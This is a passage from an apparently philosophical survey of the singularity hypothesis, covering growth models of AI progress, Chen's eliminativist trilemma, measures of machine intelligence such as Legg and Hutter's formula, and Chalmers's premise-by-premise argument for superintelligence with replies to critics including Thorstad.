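The hyperbolic curve here is 1/(1 − t), which has no value at t = 1. If dA/dt equals A raised to any power above 1, A still reaches infinity in a finite time, though it may take longer. With a power of 1.1, A reaches infinity at t = 10. Sandberg thought the most solid lesson of the models he reviewed was that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth.

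### Explosive growth without infinity

Many economic models of AI progress use powers of A, and in those models any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, shows that this result comes from the choice of formula. If dA/dt = A log A, growth eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but A is finite at every moment, so the curve has no vertical asymptote. Starting from 2, A passes a million by t = 3, when exponential growth from the same start has only reached 40.

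The paper's more important result comes from treating AI progress as a series of steps. Each generation of AI has to build the next, which takes time because it involves training a new model or manufacturing new chips. If every step takes at least a day, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot reach infinity by that date, however large the steps are. A vertical asymptote therefore requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero, as it does in the speed explosion.

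The time per generation also has to shrink quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, though slowly, and about 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years. If they take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total never passes 1.65 years, however many generations there are.

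Whether there is an asymptote depends far more on how fast the generation times shrink than on the size of the improvements. In one of the paper's examples, each generation multiplies A by 2 to the power A, but there is no asymptote because the generation times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In another, the improvements are tiny and keep getting smaller, yet A goes to infinity in a finite time because the generation times shrink very slightly faster. Most people would be far more alarmed by the first machine. Defining a singularity by its asymptote would exclude that machine, which seems a good reason to prefer Chalmers's moderate sense.

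The paper argues that generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. But a minimum generation time would not necessarily make progress slow. Suppose that no doubling in the speed explosion above can take less than a month. Nothing special then happens at the four-year date, when the computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast.

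The paper describes a plausible path on which AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth becomes faster than exponential while automation shortens the time between AI generations, then returns to exponential at machine speed before levelling off at some ceiling. Growth on this path never comes near infinity, but the middle of the path could still be an intelligence explosion.

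### Chen's trilemma

Chen criticizes *singularitarianism*, the view that a singularity is likely soon and that people should act now to make it go well, or at least keep it from harming us. Chen's trilemma, a choice between three unwelcome options, has four premises.

1. The concept of a technological singularity has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense, or no sense at all.
2. If the sense is literal, the singularity is a "mere mathematical artefact" that appears in theories but probably never in nature.
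3. If it is metaphorical, the available data underdetermine the singularitarian hypothesis, which means that they fit a rival hypothesis equally well.
4. If there is no sense at all, then the singularitarian's claims are meaningless.

Chen concludes that the concept has problems whichever option the singularitarian picks, and recommends getting rid of it, a position called *eliminativism*. He thinks researchers should stop looking for the right definition and work on real problems. He does not deny that machines could become more intelligent than people, and accepts that we can still plan for the effects of AI.

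### Taken literally

Chen supports the second premise with examples from physics. According to general relativity, density is infinite at the centre of a black hole, and physicists take this as a sign that the theory is incomplete. In a simple formula for water going down a drain, the water's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the centre. At the centre, where the distance is zero, the formula gives an infinite speed, which is impossible.

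But the drain better supports the other side. The same formula implies that water one centimetre from the centre moves ten times as fast as water ten centimetres away, and water does speed up as it gets closer. Whirlpools exist even though the formula fails at the centre. Sandberg made this argument about Newton's theory of gravity, which also contains infinities. He thought we should judge a growth model mainly by how well it fits the past and present, and that an infinity probably marks where some other process takes over.

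Sandberg found few, if any, people building these models who considered infinite progress plausible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise suggests that growth might be hyperbolic for a limited period. Capability could still increase enormously during that period, even if it were short.

A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can fit past data well and still fail as a forecast. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of world population figures, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population stopped following the curve around 1970, when its growth rate began to fall.

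Infinity is also less exotic than Chen suggests, because it can depend on the choice of measure. The Forethought paper gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, this average becomes infinite simply because the success rate has reached 100%. Such a system could still be very limited, so this kind of infinity doesn't support the idea of a literal singularity.

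Chen recognises that Chalmers accepts physical limits and claims only that intelligence might go far beyond the human level in a relatively short time. Chen replies that anyone who gives up infinity is using "singularity" in the metaphorical sense and must deal with the problems of that sense. That classification seems fair, but it means that the case against Chalmers has to rest entirely on the third premise.

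### Taken as a metaphor

The third premise is about trend curves. Chen thinks the main argument for a metaphorical singularity is the Argument from Acceleration, which works only if technological progress keeps accelerating for several more decades. Its defenders point to exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip and in the computing power and memory a dollar buys. Chen answers that the data would also fit an S-curve, which looks exponential at first.

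He is right that we can't tell an exponential curve from a logistic one using early data. In the table above, the two differ by less than 1% at time 0.5, and real measurements are rarely that accurate. By time 10, the exponential curve is more than two hundred times as high as the logistic one.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data. Sandberg reports that Theodore Modis collected turning points in the history of the universe and found that an S-curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway along. Kurzweil plotted the same turning points and concluded that the rate of major change was doubling every decade. *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) added a third possibility, growth that is faster than exponential.

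This is a good objection to anyone who extends a curve and reads off a date. But Chen also claims that the singularitarian hypothesis is probably false. Underdetermination can't establish that, because data that fit two hypotheses equally well are not evidence against either. He therefore appeals to a natural law of logistic growth. A species' population grows until food and space run out, and he thinks it would be special pleading to exempt technology.

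Even if technology does follow an S-curve, we can't infer from the law how high the ceiling is. Rabbits on an island may reach their limit after ten doublings, but that is no evidence of how far machine intelligence could go. If the ceiling is a thousand times above the human level, growth could be logistic throughout and still produce a superintelligence. The law counts against a singularity only if the ceiling is close to our own level, and Chen gives little reason to think it is.

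Chen also relies on the Slowdown Hypothesis of Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti. They argue that general intelligence involves many separate processes, some of which nobody has started to study, and that each new one needs its own research and has to work with all the others. Progress in AI should therefore slow down and eventually decline. The argument was reasonable when they made it in 2012, but AI's progress since then makes it much harder to defend.

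The larger problem with the third premise is that Good's reasoning does not rely on trend curves. It would be just as strong if computers had not improved for fifty years. Critics often overlook this. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) wrote that one gets the singularity by working exponential technological growth through "to its logical conclusion". That describes Kurzweil fairly well, but not Chalmers, who rejected extrapolation from hardware.

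Chen discusses Good mostly under the literal sense, treating the intelligence explosion as a route to infinity. He places Bostrom under the metaphorical sense because Bostrom's worked example assumes that Moore's law continues. But in Bostrom's model, a system's rate of improvement is the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Growth takes off when the system contributes more of that effort than everyone else does. An S-curve in the history of transistors would not rule this out.

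So Chen's arguments for the second and third premises do not apply to an intelligence explosion that stays finite. But Sandberg judged that historical trend data can probably neither support nor dispute an intelligence explosion, so its defenders cannot cite a century of rising trends as evidence.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes another form of underdetermination, in which measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Suppose AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would rise about 310-fold in the first year but would have no vertical asymptote, even though many people would take the first three months for the start of a hyperbola.

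### Taken as nonsense

The fourth premise is true, since meaningless words do make meaningless claims, but it adds little to his argument. Chen would need to show that "singularity" has no meaning, and his own argument suggests that it has one, because data can only underdetermine a hypothesis that means something. The data we have about Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, fit both the presence and the absence of life there, and nobody concludes that we should give up the concept of life on Europa.

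He complains, correctly, that "singularity" has no precise definition that everyone accepts, but neither does "species" in biology. He also compares Hanson to Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice in *Through the Looking-Glass* that by "glory" he means "a nice knockdown argument". The joke is fair about Hanson's choice of word, but Hanson's readers know what he means by it, just as Alice knows what Humpty Dumpty means once he has explained himself.

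### Whether to keep the word

A weaker version of Chen's proposal, dropping "singularity" but keeping "intelligence explosion", is more attractive. Sandberg complained that the word "singularity" had led many people to assume that the idea involves a mathematical infinity and to dismiss it as unphysical. If the idea had had a different name, Chen's second premise would not have applied to it. Even the wiki of LessWrong, a forum with many readers who take the idea seriously, introduces "singularity" as a term with several different meanings.

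Some researchers already use more specific terms. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions by which parts of AI development the machines would need to improve. A software explosion needs only better software, an AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs better chip factories as well. These distinctions don't require the word "singularity", which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses only for a vertical asymptote.

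Replacing "singularity" with "intelligence explosion" would lose some of the meaning. "Intelligence explosion" describes a process without specifying where it ends, so an explosion that stopped slightly above the human level would still count. "Singularity" also implies a break in history. Thorstad evidently found that claim clear enough to argue against. He kept the word when he attacked the hypothesis, and his definition includes a discontinuity after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents.

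The singularity first fascinated Chalmers because of the thought that all of human history might converge on a single point. In his 2012 reply, he admitted to being a little disappointed that later discussions had moved away from this idea. Replacing "singularity" with "intelligence explosion" would lose the idea, though his own argument never depended on it.

The new name would also keep the hardest word, "intelligence". Because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence, several recent models of an intelligence explosion instead measure how efficiently AI uses computing power. As the 2026 Forethought paper points out, this makes them models of an efficiency explosion, in which the same hardware runs more and more AI workers that may be no more intelligent than before.

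## What kind of thing intelligence and superintelligence would have to be

The singularity hypothesis can be true only if intelligence is a real property, very different systems can have more or less of it, and far more of it is possible than people have. Philosophers call these requirements ontological commitments because they concern what must exist for a claim to be true. Chalmers acknowledged that his labels AI+ and AI++ would make no sense without the first two.

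The hypothesis does not require machines to be conscious. For the purposes of his argument, Chalmers judged intelligence wholly by behaviour, since a system that produced apparently superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general intelligence they call *g*. Others think *g* is a by-product of the statistics. Even if it is real, it may not carry over to machines. People with long arms usually have long legs, but we can't infer from this that a construction crane with a long arm has long legs. This matters because, as *AI as IA* (2025) observes, writers typically explain superintelligence as "more of the same", meaning more of the general intelligence that people have.

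IQ scores can't provide the comparison because they only rank a person within a group, as Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence*. American tests usually set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so an IQ of 200 would mean ranking first among about 80 billion people, roughly ten times the number alive. An IQ of 1,000 would not describe anything a machine could do. Eden defines superintelligence partly as the level at which traditional measures stop working.

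On the third commitment, Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit. In a public conversation with Daniel Dennett, published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman 2019), he said that the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived occupy only a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. But a large space may contain little that is better than what we have. There are many ways to play tic-tac-toe, for example, but none is better than the perfect play a child can learn.

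In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) uses tic-tac-toe to illustrate a ceiling on intelligence. In a world that contained only this game, a player who never made a mistake would be as intelligent as possible, and faster computers would not change that. Hutter thinks the real world is vastly richer and sees no good argument that people are near the ceiling on intelligence there, though he cannot rule it out.

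### How an explosion can vanish

Suppose each generation of machines scores twice as high as the one before on some measure, A. Two other measures, the logarithm of A and 1 − 1/A, rank the machines in the same order.

| Generation | A | Logarithm of A (base 2) | 1 − 1/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 0.999999 |

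Intelligence explodes on the first measure, rises steadily on the second, and has almost stopped rising by generation 10 on the third. Someone who knows only how the machines rank in intelligence has no reason to prefer one of these descriptions to another.

Chalmers's argument requires each generation to improve on the last by at least some fixed amount. He conceded that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 rise in equal steps, for example, but their base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 1.58 and 2, whose steps shrink. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence reasonably well.

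Rescaling can also create an explosion, as it did for the system whose average time between mistakes became infinite. Hutter gave the example of a chess program whose skill, I, approaches a perfect 1. The formula 1/(1 − I) converts that skill into a value that grows towards infinity, just as it converts the last column of the table back into the first. He found the original scale more plausible for chess, because a perfect player doesn't seem infinitely more intelligent than a poor one. But he added that, as in a race decided by split seconds, a tiny lead near perfect skill might still determine which machines survive.

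The right scale may depend on what the intelligence is used for. Suppose the last column is the share of problems a machine solves, so that A is the average number of problems it attempts per failure. The improvement between generations 10 and 20 would be too small to notice in a student's exam results. But in a project of 10,000 steps that must all succeed, the generation 10 machine would almost certainly fail, while the generation 20 machine would have a 99% chance of success.

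Chalmers defines superintelligence by comparison with a mouse, which avoids part of the problem. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on A, the most intelligent human 1,000 and a machine 100,000. Each score is a hundred times the one before, and on a logarithmic scale the two gaps are still equal. But on the last scale the scores are 0.9, 0.999 and 0.99999. On that scale nothing could be as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse, because we are 0.099 above the mouse and only 0.001 below the maximum.

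### Capacities G and H

Chalmers also offered a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires a capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. It also requires a capacity H that people care about, and large enough gains in G must always bring some gain in H. If people can create a system with more G than they have, then, absent defeaters, both G and H will explode.

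His example is programming ability as G and some specific reasoning ability as H. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human programming ability is 1 and people write a program that is 10% better at programming than they are. It can then write one that scores 1.21, which can write one that scores 1.33, and so on, passing 100 after 49 generations. Reasoning might improve more slowly, so that a hundredfold gain in reasoning required a thousandfold gain in programming. That would take 73 generations, so a weak link between the two abilities would only delay the explosion. The doubtful assumption is the proportionality thesis, which says that the 10% steps would continue.

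Chalmers expected intelligence to correlate less well with wisdom than with, say, calculation. One possible reason is that it may take decades to find out whether advice about a marriage or a war was wise, while a programmer can find out in seconds whether a program runs. If wisdom rises with programming ability only up to the level of a sensible adult, programming ability could improve a thousandfold without any explosion of wisdom. Chalmers allowed that the same might be true of the ability to solve social problems or make peace.

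He gave two reasons for hope. The link between G and H only has to hold within some type of system that we can build, and G only has to correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H. For example, a brilliant designer may be able to design happy systems without being happy. The second reason is less reassuring about wisdom. A running coach can train people to run faster than he does because he can time them, but someone designing wise machines would need a way to tell which ones were wise.

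Using G and H improves the hypothesis because it no longer requires a single property called intelligence, but the scale problem remains. In Chalmers's formal version, H must be able to exceed any level, given enough G. Reasoning ability measured as the share of problems solved fails this condition because it can never exceed 1, though the same ability measured as problems per failure might meet it. Hutter called the use of G and H clever but complained that it gives no idea what a society of ultraintelligent beings would be like.

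### Speed, and who would notice

Hutter imagined a society of software minds in a virtual world that runs on ever faster computers. He called its inhabitants insiders and the ordinary people watching them outsiders. If the extra computing power speeds up the whole virtual world equally, the insiders notice no change within it, but the outside world seems to them to slow down. If the extra power instead supports more inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent.

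The outsiders can record events and replay them in slow motion for a while, but they fall further and further behind. Eventually they may see only noise, because maximally compressed data look random. Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one.

It could have happened unnoticed, as the formation of the first living cell did. The insiders would have gained intelligence if their ways of thinking had improved, whether or not anyone noticed, but not if their minds had only become faster. Chalmers also thought that insiders probably would notice, because some processes around them would not have sped up and better algorithms would make a difference in kind. He expected outsiders to have at least a brief period of interaction with the insiders, "or alternatively, sudden death".

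Speed and intelligence are still hard to separate. Many programs make better decisions when they have more computing time, so a mind that sped up while the world around it did not would often choose better. Hutter also asked whether, if two programs always give the same answers, the faster one is more intelligent. Chalmers proposed that we distinguish running faster from having better algorithms as well as we can, then simply decide which to call an increase in intelligence. This seems sensible, as long as we keep the same definition throughout an argument.

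### Measures that people devise

Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, praised Chalmers's article as "an exercise of sweet reasonableness". Chalmers says Dennett's only concrete objection to the argument was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to measure.

Research on animals supports the worry. Legg and Hutter report that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so a visual test would make them look stupid. Some human intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic, which are trivial for a computer.

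Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure would at least capture something we care about, so an explosion on that measure would still matter enormously. He added that the argument might also work on a measure that humans had not devised. The first reply is good if the measure directly tests what we care about, but weaker if it tests something that merely correlates with it in humans. Remembering long strings of digits, for example, is a sign of other mental abilities in a person but not in a pocket calculator.

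Legg and Hutter tried to remove the human standpoint altogether. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave a formula for it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that gives the agent rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate, giving less weight to those with longer programs. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose program is 20 bits longer counts about a millionth as much.

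The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but test-makers would mark 58 wrong.

Some of the results are appealing. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions tend to bring rewards scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

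But the formula has serious limits as a measure of superintelligence:

- No computer can calculate K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes a practical test hard to build.
- The length of a program depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this makes the measure "entirely subjective".
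- Nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. A machine could be far better than people at very complex tasks and barely gain a point.
- *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula.

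The second limit is the most damaging, and one of the formula's inventors helped establish it. If two people can choose different languages and rank the same agents differently without either making a mistake, the formula does not measure a single property that exists independently of us.

The measure also has a maximum, reached by AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run. An intelligence explosion measured this way would therefore have to level off, as in the last column of the table. Hutter thought that whether this rules out an explosion in any ordinary sense depends on how far below the maximum we are and how much small differences near it matter.

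Recent definitions are again based on human interests. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines artificial superintelligence as a general intelligence with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains "of human interest and activity". This definition has the bias Dennett complained about, but it is probably the best available because it at least specifies which tasks to look at.

### Event, period or process

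Eden found that published accounts differed on whether the singularity was an event or a period. Here it means a process that would take place over a period and might include an event, the arrival of the first superintelligence.

That event need not have an exact time, just as there is no exact moment when a tadpole becomes a frog. Chalmers allowed for this at the start of the process, writing that if no sharp line separates AI+ from lesser systems, we can start counting from any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator.

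The process also has to end in superintelligence to count as a singularity. So when Sam Altman said in 2026 that the singularity was already happening, he was partly predicting that the process under way would get that far.

Eden wrote that the emergence of superintelligence would mark "a discontinuity in our ontological and epistemological account of our existence". The ontological part seems to be about what kinds of beings exist and where we stand among them, since we would no longer be the most intelligent kind we know. Eden cites Sandberg's remark that we left the other apes behind with only a tiny advantage in solving problems and coordinating groups. The epistemological part is the event horizon again, a limit on what we can know.

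Our account of our existence can change abruptly even if the world does not. When Copernicus argued that the Earth goes round the Sun, he changed people's account of their place in the universe, but the planets moved as they had before. Similarly, machines might pass us gradually over twenty years, and most people might realise it in a single week. Eden's discontinuity is therefore compatible with a smooth growth curve, so a critic cannot refute it just by showing that progress is smooth.

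### A fast mind, a large organisation and a narrow genius

A human mind running a million times faster would live through a year in about 32 seconds. By Chalmers's definition it would be no more intelligent than before. But Chalmers also imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and he thought such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog.

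The fast mind could do five years of one person's thinking in under three minutes, so it would excel at work that needs only thought. Its advantage would be much smaller in a biology laboratory, where waiting a day for cells to grow would feel like 2,700 years. Whether it could do everything a superintelligence could do, given enough time, depends on whether there are ideas that an ordinary person could never reach. Nobody knows whether there are, so it is safer to call such a mind superhuman in speed.

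A large organisation can already do things that no individual can, such as designing and building an airliner. Robin Hanson, as Awret summarises him, thought we should track such collective feats in an intelligence explosion, rather than the abilities of individual systems. Hutter was more cautious. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he saw no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. For example, a thousand weak chess players voting on every move would not play at grandmaster level.

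Most people would not call an aircraft manufacturer a superintelligence, partly because its abilities are narrow and partly because it consists of people. The second reason does not apply to a company of AI systems. *From AGI to ASI* allows a single superintelligence to be a collective of millions of copies working in parallel. Such a collective could easily beat one person, so comparing it with a human organisation of similar size would be more informative. Organisations also show that superhuman performance is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Companies have existed for centuries, and the ability of some to build aircraft has not made them proportionately better at creating better companies.

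The last case is a system that is superhuman in mathematics but weak at open-ended research, which requires deciding which questions are worth asking. It is not a superintelligence under the broad definitions. *From AGI to ASI* excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. *AI as IA* reports that Bostrom calls such a system a "domain-specific" superintelligence. Mathematics is much broader than Go and has many more uses, but "virtually all" domains is a demanding standard, and a system with one serious weakness may fail it.

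This mathematical system might still start an intelligence explosion. Chalmers noted that an explosion could in principle begin with a system well below the human level overall, as long as it could improve itself or design better successors. If designing AI mostly means solving well-defined mathematical problems, the system may have the capacity G that his argument needs, but if the hard part is choosing which problems to solve, it could prove many theorems without producing a better designer.

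## The argument for superintelligence, premise by premise

Even with a suitable measure of intelligence, anyone who expects machines to go far beyond the human level on it needs a reason. The argument that Chalmers published in 2010 is the usual starting point for philosophers. In outline, it runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades.
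4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Here "before long" means within centuries, and "before too long" allows an extra century or so for the second and third steps. Chalmers thought "within years" was also a reasonable estimate for those steps, but he chose decades because the slower claim is easier to defend and still interesting. He added "absent defeaters" to every line to allow for disasters and for decisions not to build such systems.

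The argument is valid, which means that anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion.

### Premise 1: there will be AI

Chalmers supported the first premise mainly with the emulation argument. He argued that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, and that before long people will be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. Because he measures intelligence by behaviour, a successful emulation of a person would count as AI.

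Philosophers had been attacking each of these steps for decades. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about what formal systems cannot prove, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that a computational machine could emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind.

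Chalmers replied that AI need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose, for instance, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture, but engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. The objection from Searle and Block does not affect an argument about behaviour. The remaining possibility is that a non-physical mind influences the brain in a way that nobody can copy. Chalmers saw little evidence for this but did not consider the matter entirely settled.

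Several contributors to the 2012 symposium also attacked this premise. Selmer Bringsjord suggested that human minds belong to a more powerful class of computation than any AI we could build. Chalmers saw little reason to believe this, and added that if it were true, our brains would presumably be using some natural process that we could also use in a machine.

Susan Greenfield feared that AI would leave out understanding, Francis Heylighen embodiment, and Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers answered that designers could give a machine a body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its surroundings. Igor Aleksander thought that designing a mind better than ours would require complete knowledge of our own. But someone could copy a brain by brute force and then learn how it worked by experimenting on the copy.

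Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate before long. Chalmers replied that he had allowed centuries partly to make the premise more plausible. He expected people to be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100, and he allowed a second century for any remaining structure and a third for the body and its environment. He admitted that these estimates "are not science", but a critic would still have to argue that centuries are not enough.

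The second argument for the premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Plotnitsky's worry about complexity is more serious here because the history of evolution is far more complex than a brain. Chalmers replied that artificial evolution would not have to repeat that history, since any similar process that produced intelligence would be enough.

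Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised the subtler problem that our own existence may be very weak evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where it did. They would observe the same thing if it evolved almost everywhere.

One reply is the self-indication assumption, which Shulman and Bostrom discuss and Chalmers finds fairly attractive. On this assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are many intelligent beings, and there would be more of them if intelligence evolved easily. Another reply is that octopuses evolved intelligence separately from us. We would have been here to notice whether or not they had, so their intelligence is some evidence that evolving it is not extraordinarily hard. Shulman and Bostrom did not think the issue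 was clear-cut, and Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. This does not weaken the premise much, since one sound argument for it is enough.

### Premise 2: from AI to AI+

The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If people create AI by an extendible method, they will soon be able to improve the method a little further and get AI+. Ordinary programming is extendible because almost every program can be improved, and machine learning is extendible too. Biological reproduction, the usual way of making human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible because, as Chalmers pointed out, getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent.

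Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is just more like the original brain. This leaves a gap in the argument, since emulation best supports premise 1 but other methods best support premise 2. To fill the gap, Chalmers suggested that emulations would help people find an extendible method, for example by running on faster hardware or by letting researchers experiment on them. This is plausible, but it adds a prediction to the argument.

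A critic could also claim that people are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to create intelligence stops exactly at our level. Chalmers thought neither claim was very plausible on its face. Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers agreed that a single method was unlikely to take us all the way to AI++, but premise 2 requires only that a method be extended slightly, and premise 3 does not mention extendible methods. He expected more intelligent systems to keep inventing new methods.

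### Premise 3: from AI+ to AI++

Chalmers supports the third premise by restating Good's reasoning as a mathematical induction, which works like a row of dominoes. He calls the first AI+ "AI₁", its creator "AI₀", and the difference in intelligence between them δ (delta).

- If there is AI+, then AI₁ exists, by definition.
- Each machine in the series will, absent defeaters, create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ.
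- Enough steps of size δ lead to AI++.

The third step could fail if δ were a fixed number of points and AI++ were too many points away. Chalmers therefore suggested treating δ as a ratio, such as 10%, and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

The second step relies on the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, if a machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best machine its creator could design. Chalmers called this the most crucial assumption in the argument. It only has to hold for some type of system that we can build, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence.

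The table below shows what happens if designers start at a level of 1 and the first machine is 10% better. In the first row, every later gain is also 10%. In the other rows, each gain is a fixed fraction of the previous one.

| Size of each new gain | Level after 10 generations | After 49 generations | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 2.6 | 107 | no limit |
| 98% of the last | 2.4 | 21 | about 130 |
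| 90% of the last | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Half of the last | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The first row matches the earlier programming example. The last is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, in which intelligence increases by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, and levels off about 21% above where it started. Every machine in that row is still more intelligent than the one that designed it, as Good's reasoning requires.

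The second row shows that the thesis being slightly false may not be enough to defeat the argument. If each gain is 98% of the last, the machines still pass 100 after about 144 generations, but if it is 90%, they never reach three times the starting level. It is hard to see how anyone could tell 98% from 90% just by thinking about the nature of intelligence.

The induction also includes no timescale. Forty-nine generations would take 490 years at ten years each, and would have to average about seven months each to fit into thirty years. Chalmers supported "within decades" by adding that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than our brains.

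Bringsjord's second objection was that no ordinary computer can create a system from a more powerful class of computation, so a series of ordinary computers could never produce AI++. Chalmers replied that mice and Einstein may both belong to the ordinary class, so it may include very different levels of intelligence. He also thought that a computer able to manipulate physical objects might assemble a machine of the more powerful class. The first reply seems sufficient, since the definition of AI++ does not require a new class of computation.

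McDermott's claim that the gains might shrink towards a limit is a more serious objection to the proportionality thesis, although he gave little reason to expect this. Chalmers answered that small differences in design ability tend to produce much larger differences in the systems designed. He also distinguished hill-climbing from "hill-leaping". A designer who only makes small improvements can get stuck on top of a low hill, where every small change makes things worse, while a more intelligent designer might see a higher hill elsewhere and jump to it. But this does not establish how many higher hills there are. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis, on which he thought the argument might largely depend.

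### Objections to the conclusion

Robin Hanson was one of two commentators who could have accepted all three premises, but he thought the conclusion too weak to matter. He observed that over the past 100,000 years, human communities had already become more capable by something like the gap between a mouse and a person, and he suggested that faster modern growth could produce a similar gain within centuries. Chalmers complained that Hanson gave no argument for so large a speed-up. If Hanson were right, though, the conclusion would be true for a different reason.

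Jesse Prinz argued that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and we are living in a simulation run by superintelligent beings. He thought our creators would destroy us before we reached AI++ and became a threat to them. Chalmers expected most simulations to run unobserved, perhaps millions at a time overnight, with safeguards that left them little danger to their creators. Prinz's disaster would also count as a defeater, so it doesn't contradict the argument's conclusion, which is only about what will happen without defeaters.

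### Thorstad's five reasons

Chalmers had hoped for criticism of the growth assumptions, and it came twelve years later in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad was willing to assume that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines might come close to the human level, but he disputed the growth that is supposed to follow.

He defined the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a fundamental break in human history. By then, the machines would be several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, so he thought the hypothesis required much faster growth. He cited a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months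 and approaches infinity as it nears 18 months.

His first reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims, by which he means claims that are improbable before we look at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. The rule is sound, but someone who finds Good's reasoning plausible will not agree that the claim is extraordinary. His case therefore depends mostly on the other four reasons.

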